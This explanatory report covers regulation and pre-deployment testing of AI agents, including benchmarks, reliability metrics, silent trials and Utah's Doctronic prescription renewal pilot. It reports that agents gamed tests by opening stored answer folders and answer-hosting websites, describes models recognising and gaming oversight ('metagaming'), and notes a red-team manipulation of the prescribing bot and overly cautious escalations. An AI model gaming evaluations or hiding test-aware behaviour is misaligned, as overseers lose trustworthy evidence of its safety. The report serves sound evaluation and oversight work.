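The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places additional duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or helps keep one safe, or because its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain both routes, but they are a consultation draft and could still change.

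In education, a system is high-risk if it marks work that counts towards a final grade, even if it only proposes the mark. So are systems that decide admissions, place students at a level or watch for cheating during exams. Tutoring and feedback that do not affect a grade are not classed as high-risk.

In finance, the list covers systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness, or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance, but it excludes fraud detection. The European Commission describes the list as exhaustive, so an agent that only moves savings would not be on it, however much money it controls. The product route is unlikely to cover such an agent either, because the Commission does not count purely financial loss as endangering people or property.

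Health care systems can be high-risk by either route. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, and systems that sort emergency calls. Medical-device software is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. A renewal agent's status therefore depends on whether it is a medical device and, if so, whether it needs that outside assessment.

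Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limitations, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop the system. The Article does not generally require a person to approve every decision, so it can allow people to review decisions afterwards, or review only a sample, if the oversight is effective.

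An institution cannot avoid the high-risk class just by adding a human reviewer. Dividing a high-risk job among several agents does not avoid it either, because the Commission would assess the linked agents as one system. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow procedural work, such as averaging marks that teachers have already given, unless the system profiles people.

Most of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them. They now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A school can therefore use a marking agent before the Act's high-risk duties apply, though it must still obey data protection and education law.

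### Singapore's framework

In Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which the government launched in January 2026, IMDA asks organisations to consider what an agent can do and how likely it is to go wrong, whereas the EU's list starts from a system's purpose. The factors include access to sensitive data, the ability to change records, reversibility, the complexity of the task and exposure to outside systems. IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments. The savings agent would therefore need approval at some point under Singapore's guidance, although it is probably not high-risk in the EU.

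Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA can revise voluntary guidance quickly, and published a new version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. But the framework leaves each organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, even when its patients or customers would bear most of the harm. In its advice on the agent platform OpenClaw, IMDA recommends an inexpensive check on that judgement. Before launch, staff should attempt actions the agent is not supposed to take and confirm that the system blocks them.

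## Test the agent before it affects anyone

Before launch, an institution can use question sets, simulated cases, repeated runs, hostile testing and a silent trial to look for bad decisions that its limits on the agent would not block. These tests generally become more realistic and more expensive in that order, so it makes sense to reject a poor agent early. Good results in the cheaper tests are much weaker evidence than bad results, because those tests leave out most of what makes real work difficult.

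### Question sets

In a question-set test, a model answers written problems and has its replies graded. One of the best known in health care is OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 5,000 realistic scenarios in 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Another model, GPT-4.1, grades the replies against 48,000 medical criteria, about ten per scenario. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness and communication. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

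Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* lists a system called MDIA as the top scorer in May 2026, with 62.7 on this later version of HealthBench. ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59 and answers written by physicians scored 43.7. The physicians' low score doesn't mean that a clinic would be safer without them, because HealthBench grades only written answers. It doesn't test whether an agent would open the right patient's record, notice a missing test result or send the correct order. A total score also doesn't show whether a reply lost points for clumsy wording or for missing a dangerous drug interaction.

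Question sets are useful for ruling out models that lack the necessary knowledge. They are poor evidence that an agent can do a job.

### Simulated cases with tools

A simulated case lets the agent act, but on invented accounts or in a closed system. Many later tests follow the design of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. The agent must talk to the customer, follow the company's rules and change a database. It passes if the final database matches the correct one and its replies contain the required information.

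This way of grading is fast and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the conversation. But as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can break a rule and still pass, for example by processing a return the customer never confirmed. A bank that uses such a test should check the agent's steps as well as the final balances.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to banking. Agents had to find the relevant rules among roughly 700 linked documents before changing an account, and the best succeeded on about 25.5% of first attempts. Searching was only part of the difficulty. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), the best models reached only about 40% even when they received the necessary documents at the start.

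Other finance tests use real documents. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, wrote 927 questions about public company filings at the level of a junior investment banking analyst. Agents can search filings and the web, look up share prices and use a calculator. Three language models grade the answers. Answers can earn partial credit, but an error in an essential fact or number means no credit.

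Google's Gemini 4 Argon led version 2 of Vals AI's *Finance Agent* test in late October 2026 with 65.4%. The best score fell to 55.8% when an answer had to pass every check. The top score was 84.8% for analysing earnings but 34.5% for building financial models. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, came 34th with 53.5%, so a model's general reputation is a poor guide to how well it will do a particular job.

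Vals AI has since replaced version 2 with version 2.1. Each question in the test has one correct answer by design, whereas a financial adviser often has to work out what a client needs. The test also involves no clients or payments, so an agent could do very well on it and still recommend an unsuitable product or send money to the wrong account.

### Repeated runs and pass^k

Because a model's responses vary, one success doesn't show that an agent will succeed again. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If an agent succeeds half the time, its pass@8 is 99.6% but its pass^8 is only 0.4%. Pass^k is the more relevant measure for work such as making bank payments, where a failed attempt can't be thrown away like a version of a program that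 doesn't work.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To have a 95% chance of 20 in a row, the agent would need to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

An average success rate is not enough to calculate pass^k, because some tasks are harder than others. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks in τ-bench. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. Yao and colleagues measured about 25%, which suggests that the model completed some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

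An institution can work around an agent's failures more easily if they are confined to certain kinds of case. Suppose agent A succeeds 95% of the time on every kind of case, while agent B always succeeds on 95% of cases and always fails on the rest. Their pass^20, the average chance of succeeding in all 20 attempts at the same case, is 36% and 95% respectively. Yet each has the same 36% chance of handling the next 20 randomly chosen patients correctly. If agent B always fails with kidney patients, the clinic can discover this and send those patients to a doctor, but it can't do the same with agent A, which might fail with any patient.

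To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n runs:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged across tasks

With nine successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^5 is 126/252, or 50%. Estimating pass^20 requires at least 20 runs of every task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them every time, sometimes or never. A clinic could withhold the "never" tasks from the agent and investigate the "sometimes" tasks before deciding what to delegate.

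### How reliable recent agents are

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent study. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, gave tools a 20% chance of failing and asked the models how confident they were.

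Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80%, while the overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Most models handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the team reworded a request. Patients and customers will phrase their requests in many different ways, so this weakness is likely to matter in practice.

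The confidence results also mean that an institution can't assume an agent will hand over the right cases just because it is instructed to escalate when unsure. Recent models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but not consistently better at identifying which tasks they will get wrong. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence was almost no help in predicting whether a particular answer was correct.

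The claim that reliability has barely improved depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues measure it. They score the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, while one that always fails scores 1, the maximum. This separates consistency from ability, as they intended, but a weak model can lose points as it starts to solve some tasks. Pass^k is more useful for deciding what to delegate because it gives no credit for consistent failure. The study also includes no model newer than May 2026 and uses only one set of supporting software for each benchmark.

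Rabanser and colleagues recommend minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot into regular use. They point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a helpful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. The institution should base the minimum scores on the harm an error would do, and set them before it sees the test results.

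### Errors in the tests themselves

Many published scores are less exact than they look. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers in the answer key and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was significantly higher on the corrected set. Coding tests have similar faults. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce research results by running the original code, Claude Opus 4.5 scored far higher after researchers changed its supporting software and corrected some grading errors. Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard now lists CORE-Bench as solved.

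Faults can raise scores too. The Princeton team found that its own set-up for GAIA had stored the correct answers in a folder the agents could open. Some agents also went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The team has closed these loopholes. Published figures can be wrong even when the tasks are correct. For example, OpenAI had to revise GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench values in September 2026.

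A hospital or bank should read a sample of the tasks, including some that the agent passed, and check the answers by hand. It should also write some test cases of its own and never publish them.

### Hostile testing

In hostile testing, often called red teaming, people try to make the agent break its limits. They might pose as another customer, put misleading text in a document or pressure the agent to make an exception. This testing has to be done separately because ordinary reliability tests leave it out. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, did not test deliberate attacks.

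Security researchers say they manipulated the AI system used in Utah's prescription renewal pilot (Axios, *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, 2026). According to SC Media, the pilot programme and Doctronic, the start-up behind the system, replied that the pilot cannot renew controlled drugs and has additional safeguards. The researchers' firm specialises in this kind of testing, so it has a commercial interest in finding flaws. But the reply is reassuring only if the safeguards work even when someone has misled the model, which an independent tester could check.

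A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but not how often anyone will exploit it. A failed attack proves even less, since the next attacker may have more skill or time. The institution should repeat the successful attacks after each repair and whenever the agent changes, because an update can reopen an old weakness.

### When a model recognises a test

Some models reason about the test as well as the task. In its safety information for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls it "metagaming" when a model considers how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. In the more serious form, "oversight gaming", the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI currently measures metagaming only in the model's written reasoning, so it could miss a model that recognises a test without writing this down.

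A model may recognise a test, and even mention it, and still do the task honestly. But a test that is easy to recognise can't rule out that the agent will behave worse in real work. The clues may be subtle. The Princeton team found the benchmark's name in the file paths it gave to agents, and removed it.

Testers can use realistic names, dates and records in simulated cases, and avoid obvious traps. They can also compare how the agent behaves in these cases and in a silent trial. If it asks for approval much more often in the simulation, its results there are probably too favourable.

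### Real people and a different mix of cases

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) showed how much can go wrong when people use a capable model. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and 1,298 people in the UK decided what might be wrong and whether to seek care. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or another source of their choice. Most of the last group used an internet search or their own knowledge.

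| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and significantly worse at naming a condition. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the user's first message left out important information. The user added more later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model suggested a relevant condition, users often left it out of their final answer.

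Medical exam questions and simulated patients did not predict these failures. Some models scored over 80% on exam questions about a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using them got that scenario right. Simulated patients did better than real people and varied less, and the two groups' results were only weakly related. This casts some doubt on every test that uses a simulated customer, including τ-bench.

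The three models are now old, and the participants were acting out a scenario rather than describing their own symptoms. A newer model might ask better questions, and a renewal agent that asks fixed questions and reads the patient's record depends less on what the patient volunteers. The gap could therefore be quite different in size, so a clinic needs to measure it with its own patients, including those who are old, anxious or not fluent in the language.

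The mix of cases in the test can also differ from the mix in the clinic. Suppose an agent is right in 99% of simple renewals and 80% of complicated ones. If 90% of the test cases are simple, it scores 97.1%. If 60% of the clinic's renewals are simple, it will be right 91.4% of the time there, so its error rate will nearly triple, from 2.9% to 8.6%.

### The silent trial

In a silent trial the agent meets the real mix of cases, while staff make the actual decisions without seeing the agent's.

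*The silent trial* describes how such a trial exposed a failure in a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. The model's AUC was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50 on live cases. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The live cases differed from the earlier data in the children's ages and the side of the affected kidney, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected these problems, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials. This model only interpreted images, but an agent that relies on patient records could fail for the same reasons.

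For a prescribing agent, the trial should record at least the following:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Every eligible case, including crashes and escalations | Leaving out the difficult cases would raise the success rate |
| The exact version of the model, instructions, tools and permissions | The results apply only to that version |
| The information available when the agent decided | A test result that arrived later would make the task too easy |
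| Each step, including any action the system blocked | A correct decision can hide an attempt to exceed the limits |
| The agent's decision and the doctor's, with times | Neither should have influenced the other |
| The severity of each possible error | An unnecessary referral is much less serious than an overdose |
| The patient's age, language and main conditions | A good average can hide poor results for one group |
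| What happened to the patient afterwards | The doctor and the agent may both have been wrong |

The doctor's decision is not always right, so when the agent and the doctor disagree, independent doctors should judge both decisions without knowing which was the agent's. They should also check a sample of cases where the two agreed, to find errors both made. The clinic has to decide in advance how many cases it needs, which depends mainly on how rare the errors are.

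A silent trial can also create an ethical problem, which *Transforming sepsis management* raises for systems that predict serious illness without alerting clinicians. If the agent notices a dangerous drug interaction that the doctor missed, it would be wrong to let the patient take the drug just to keep the experiment clean. Someone outside the treating team should see urgent warnings immediately and be able to step in. The trial should still record the doctor's original decision, so that the intervention does not hide the mistake.

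Agents are harder to test silently than models that read images. A renewal agent may need to ask the patient a question that the doctor never asked, so the answer won't be in the record. The clinic can let the agent interview the patient while a doctor makes the decision separately, but then the trial is no longer completely silent. In banking, if an agent proposes a different transfer, the trial can't show what the customer would have done next. Silent trials therefore test single decisions better than long conversations.

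A silent trial also leaves out how staff react to the agent. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that such a trial can assess accuracy, speed and technical faults, but can't directly establish whether the system saves time. Nor can it show whether doctors would notice the agent's mistakes once they start to rely on it.

### Who should run the tests

The developer knows the agent best and can test it most cheaply, but also profits from a good result. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the only publication about Doctronic's technology was a paper by the company's own scientists, which nobody had independently reviewed. Doctronic planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in the year. A hospital can't judge whether a company's results are accurate from the company's summary alone.

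Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of assurance in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. At the first, an institution compiles existing evidence to support its claims about the agent. At the second, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at the third, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. A high average score can't make up for failing a minimum safety requirement, and changing the model or adding a tool can invalidate the result. The proposal is a working draft, so there is no evidence yet that it prevents harm, but its distinction between a claim, an internal test and an independent test would also be useful in hospitals and schools.

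The developer can run the question sets and the first simulations, as long as it hands over the full results, including failed runs. The institution should run the silent trial, because it has the real cases and can see what happened afterwards. Outsiders should do the hostile testing and check a sample of the other results. Regulators can also take part, as the UK's financial regulator does through live testing with firms. A small clinic or school that can't afford all this could share the cost with others that use the same agent. Each would still need a short silent trial with its own patients or pupils.

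## Release the agent in stages: prescription renewals in Utah

An agent that does well in its early tests usually moves from a silent trial to prior approval, then to retrospective review and finally to sampled review. Utah's prescription renewal programme is a useful example because the state has published some early results, its replies to critics and its agreement with the company that runs the agent.

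### What changes at each stage

| Stage | When does a person check? | What happens to a wrong decision? | What can the institution learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Staff decide every case themselves | It has no effect | How the agent's decisions compare with independent ones |
| Prior approval | Before each action | The reviewer can stop it | Whether the agent works with real patients and staff |
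| Retrospective review | After every action | It takes effect, but a reviewer should find it | How the agent performs when nobody approves its decisions first |
| Sampled review | After a share of actions | It takes effect, and usually nobody checks it | Whether performance is changing |

Risk increases most when the agent moves from prior approval to retrospective review, because errors can then reach patients before a doctor sees them. Retrospective review therefore needs a deadline. A doctor who checks a renewal within the hour, rather than at the end of the month, may be able to cancel it before the patient collects the drug. Sampled review saves most of the reviewers' time, but checking a random tenth of cases will miss about nine errors in ten. Reviewers could catch more of the serious errors by checking every renewal of the riskiest drugs and fewer of the rest.

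Prior approval does not fully replace a silent trial, because the reviewer normally sees the agent's recommendation before deciding and may sometimes agree out of deference. Prior approval is also expensive, since the institution pays for both the agent and the reviewer. This gives the institution a financial reason to end this stage early, so before launch it should decide how many cases it needs, what results the agent must achieve and who will judge them.

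### What Doctronic's agent may do

Doctronic, the start-up behind the agent, also offers a free health chatbot and paid video visits with doctors. State law normally allows only licensed professionals to authorise a renewal, but Utah runs a "regulatory sandbox", in which officials can suspend enforcement of particular rules while a company tests a product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic's test. Although the document is titled a draft, the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. The state announced the programme in January 2026, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

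The agent may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192. The list includes treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as milder products such as melatonin and vitamin D. The agent may not renew controlled drugs, start a new drug or change a patient's treatment. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

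A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent reads the drug and dose, and matches the name to the patient's identity.
3. The agent looks up the patient in Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a doctor takes the case.
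4. The agent asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests the patient should have had.
5. The agent compares the answers with clinical guidelines, and either approves the renewal or escalates the case.

The agent, patients and pharmacists can all escalate a case. The agent must hand over any case that is complex, contains conflicting information or raises a safety concern. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can refer a renewal to a Doctronic doctor, and Doctronic must tell them which renewals came from an AI system. The company must also log every decision, and a language model checks every conversation for problems.

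These are sensible limits, but the agent depends heavily on what the patient remembers and chooses to tell it. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy supplied a drug last month, but not that a blood test last week showed the drug was no longer safe for the patient.

### 250 patients, then 1,000, then a sample

The agreement begins with prior approval, without a silent trial. A doctor licensed in Utah must review each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the agent sends renewals directly and doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The company must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall performance every year.

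In place of a silent trial, Doctronic's proposal cites the company's own study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The agent's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was in line with the clinician's in 99.2%. But urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, so the study is weak evidence that an agent can tell whether a drug someone has taken for years is still right for them.

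For doctors' review, the signed agreement refers only to the first 250 patients, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford summary of a commentary on the pilot, gives the same figure. Some press reports describe the stages differently. Becker's Hospital Review reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would mean 2,250 prescriptions across the nine classes on the list.

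Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the stage after prior approval as a check on 10% of cases, which would cover only about 100 of the 1,000 patients. The published agreement instead requires doctors to review every case retrospectively at that stage. The office can amend the safety protocol in writing, so a later change is possible.

The version in Becker's would have been safer. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, the average is only 1.3 patients per drug. Some patients renew several drugs, but common drugs probably account for most requests, so the agent could start to act alone on a rarer drug that no doctor had seen it renew. A better rule would require a doctor's prior approval for each drug until doctors had reviewed enough renewals of that drug, or at least of closely related ones.

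The agreement also does not specify how good any result must be before the agent moves to the next stage. It names measures for each stage, starting with the share of requests the agent approves, how often doctors agree and whether the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Later stages add how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, how satisfied patients are and how long a renewal takes. Doctronic must also report any harm it learns of.

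The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before prior approval ends. Officials can also cancel the agreement at any time, for any reason, so they can respond to problems that no pass mark would cover. But without a published standard, patients and doctors cannot easily tell whether the officials' decision followed from the evidence.

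### The first five months

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both report them as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| What the agent did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72%) | The first doctor agreed | 655 |
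| | The first doctor did not agree, but a second did | 43 |
| | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalated to a doctor (28%) | The escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| | The escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. At least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. The requests for information partly answer how dangerous the disputed cases were, since asking for a test is much less alarming than finding that a drug would injure someone. After about three months, Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements as nonexistent, minor or minor to moderate, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

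I think 91% is a better estimate than 97% of how often a doctor agrees with the agent. Second doctors reviewed only the renewals that the first doctor had questioned, so they could only raise the agreement rate. They accepted about two-thirds of those renewals. If they had also checked the 655 that the first doctor approved, they might have questioned some of them.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, has the same problem when it claims that reviewers agree with the agent as often as they agree with each other. To show this, two doctors would have to judge the same ordinary cases independently, but the published percentages describe second opinions only on disputed cases.

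Both doctors also worked from information that the agent had collected. If the agent did not ask about a symptom, or the patient did not mention it, the reviewer would probably not know. A doctor who interviewed some of the patients separately could find out how often this happens.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and their company benefits if the agent passes, though they may have judged every case honestly. The state has since started an independent review.

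How much the percentages can prove depends heavily on the number of cases, which neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The agent was still under prior approval about seven months after launch. If Doctronic was following the agreement's count, it had treated no more than 250 patients by then, but the state may have kept prior approval in place for longer. There could also be more requests than patients, because Doctronic says many people return for a second or third prescription.

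Doctors considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. These are less worrying than unsafe approvals, but Human Progress reports that patients whose renewals the agent did not recommend got a telehealth appointment, so some had to see a doctor unnecessarily. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. The state accepts that less caution could improve access but says it is in no hurry. Any such change would make the existing results less relevant, because the tuned agent would approve cases that the tested version had passed to a doctor.

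The state has much less evidence about benefits. In its three-month update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had no robust evidence yet because it had scheduled most measures of benefit for later stages. It had anecdotal reports that patients liked the round-the-clock service and the choice of languages. The argument that delay does harm depends on evidence such as how long each renewal took and whether the patient had already run out of medicine. Putting safety first is reasonable, but Doctronic could have recorded both from the first patient.

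### Legion's stricter standard

Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, a psychiatric clinic that uses AI, covers a narrower job. Legion's agent renews prescriptions for non-controlled drugs, such as SSRI antidepressants, for stable psychiatric patients. It is not allowed to renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, which are sedatives. Its hard stops include suicidality, signs of mania, severe side effects and pregnancy.

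Legion's stages are almost the same as Doctronic's, but they count requests instead of patients and have pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the agent passes the first stage if doctors agree with it on more than 98% of 250 requests, which they review before the prescription goes out. To pass the second, it needs agreement on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which doctors review afterwards. This allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. After that, a random sample is reviewed each month.

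Doctronic's reported results would miss this standard if the two companies measure agreement in the same way. For 250 recommended renewals, a 91% agreement rate would mean about 22 disagreements, and even a 97% rate would mean seven or eight. If unnecessary escalations also counted as disagreements, Doctronic's overall agreement rate would be about 85%. But Legion might not count a request for more information as a disagreement, which would make its standard easier to meet.

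A narrower job may also make high agreement easier, so Doctronic's agent is not necessarily worse than Legion's. But the two drug lists overlap. Doctronic's includes sertraline, a common SSRI, so a patient could renew the same type of antidepressant through an agent with a 98% pass mark or one with no published pass mark. There is no obvious medical reason for this difference.

Legion's pass marks are an improvement, but they treat all disagreements as equal. An agent could pass with four dangerous renewals in 250 or fail because of six trivial disagreements. A separate limit on serious errors would deal with this. Legion could also raise its score by escalating every difficult case, which would be safe but would leave doctors with most of the hard work. Finally, a reviewer who knows that a fifth disagreement will fail the agent may hesitate to record it. Independent reviewers would help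 prevent this.

### The medical board's demand for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic programme immediately. They argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and look for side effects and interactions. Without this review, they said, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that they had learned of the programme only after it started, even though the agreement requires the company's performance results to be shared with the state medical board.

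Being left out of the planning seems to have added to the board members' distrust. Alan Smith, who chairs the board, told reporters that officials had in effect said the board had no say. In July, the Associated Press reported that five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the programme.

The state refused the next day. Officials said that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal before it reached the pharmacy, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. I think these were good enough reasons not to suspend the programme in April. But they don't address the board's greatest fear, which is what will happen once doctors stop approving each renewal.

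The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed that question more fully in its *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026). It argued that ordinary renewals are often less thorough than the board suggested. Clinicians may work through a queue of requests with little review of recent test results, and a Utah pharmacist can already supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without a doctor's permission. The office also cited an estimate that 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed.

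These comparisons are only partly convincing. A pharmacist's emergency refill covers 30 days or the quantity last supplied, and the pharmacist may know the patient. The office acknowledges that a patient's full medical record is most useful in managing long-term disease, which is what Doctronic's agent does. The estimate also doesn't show how many deaths easier renewals would prevent, since people stop taking drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness too.

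The office considered three responses. It could require the agent to have the patient's medical record or a telehealth visit before renewing a prescription, encourage patients to share their record or book a visit, or change nothing. It recommended the second option, under which Doctronic would have to ask patients to share their record or book a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they refused. According to one estimate in the memo, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement might exclude many of the people the programme is meant to help.

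The office also argued that a strict requirement would add little safety, because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memo asks for laboratory results in connection with several drugs on the list. The office proposed these changes:

- **Flecainide**, which treats an irregular heartbeat, should come off the list, along with similar drugs.
- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which help to prevent blood clots, need questions about bleeding before each renewal, and any positive answer should go to a doctor. Patients should also see a doctor at about 90 days, and a doctor should review them twice a year after that, with current laboratory results on file.
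- **Prednisone and similar steroids** should not be renewable by the agent alone when the patient is on a short course. Long-term users of prednisone should see a doctor at 60 days and then every quarter.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a diuretic for high blood pressure, needs a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at 90 days.

These safeguards fit the risks much better than one rule for all 192 drugs, but they leave gaps. The list also includes ticagrelor, another drug that helps prevent clots, and furosemide, another diuretic, but neither appears in the memo.

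Utah later told the board that it had removed one drug, strengthened requirements for medical records and continuity of care, clarified liability and begun outside validation of Doctronic's data. The removed drug was presumably flecainide, and Fierce Healthcare's later count of 191 drugs fits this. Officials also set up a joint working group with the board.

The board didn't get the suspension it wanted, but its members' criticism probably made the programme safer. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch and had some drugs removed, yet flecainide was still on it. The state reconsidered the drug only after members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns in public. The state would have done better to ask them before the first patient used the system.

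### The position by November 2026

In July, doctors were still reviewing every order from Doctronic's agent, though many reports describe it as renewing prescriptions without a doctor. The Associated Press reported that month that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. Neither Doctronic nor the state appears to have announced that change since.

It is also unclear whether the agreement is still in force. It ran for 12 months from the last signature, so it was due to end around 24 October 2026. Doctronic could ask for one extension of up to 12 months but had to ask at least 30 days before the end. Neither side appears to have announced an extension.

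Even with the full extension, the agreement could expire before doctors finish the retrospective review. If the agent handled no more than 250 patients in its first seven months, the next 1,000 would take at least 28 months at the same rate. The rate could rise if demand grows once patients no longer have to wait for approval.

Meanwhile, the state has approved three more health care pilots, which it announced on 5 October. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes what they cover:

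| Company | What its AI system will do | Who reviews its work at first |
|---|---|---|
| August AI | Renew non-controlled drugs for stable adults for 30, 60 or 90 days | Licensed prescribers |
| Nolla Health | Prescribe treatment for mild to moderate acne | Two doctors |
| Expect Fitness | Assign diagnosis codes from a questionnaire and draft exercise plans for pelvic floor problems | Physical therapists |

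August AI's job is similar to Doctronic's, but Nolla's system goes further because it can start a treatment. According to the French report *L'Utah va devenir le premier État à autoriser l'IA*, the system will assess photographs and choose from a short list of drugs that patients apply to the skin. The risk of grave harm is probably lower than with a heart drug, but Nolla's system has to decide whether the patient has acne at all, while a renewal agent can rely on a doctor's earlier diagnosis.

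All three companies need the state's written permission before moving to a stage with less supervision. Doctronic's agreement is less clear, because it sets the number of patients for each stage but doesn't explicitly require such permission. None of the three pilots had started by early October. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

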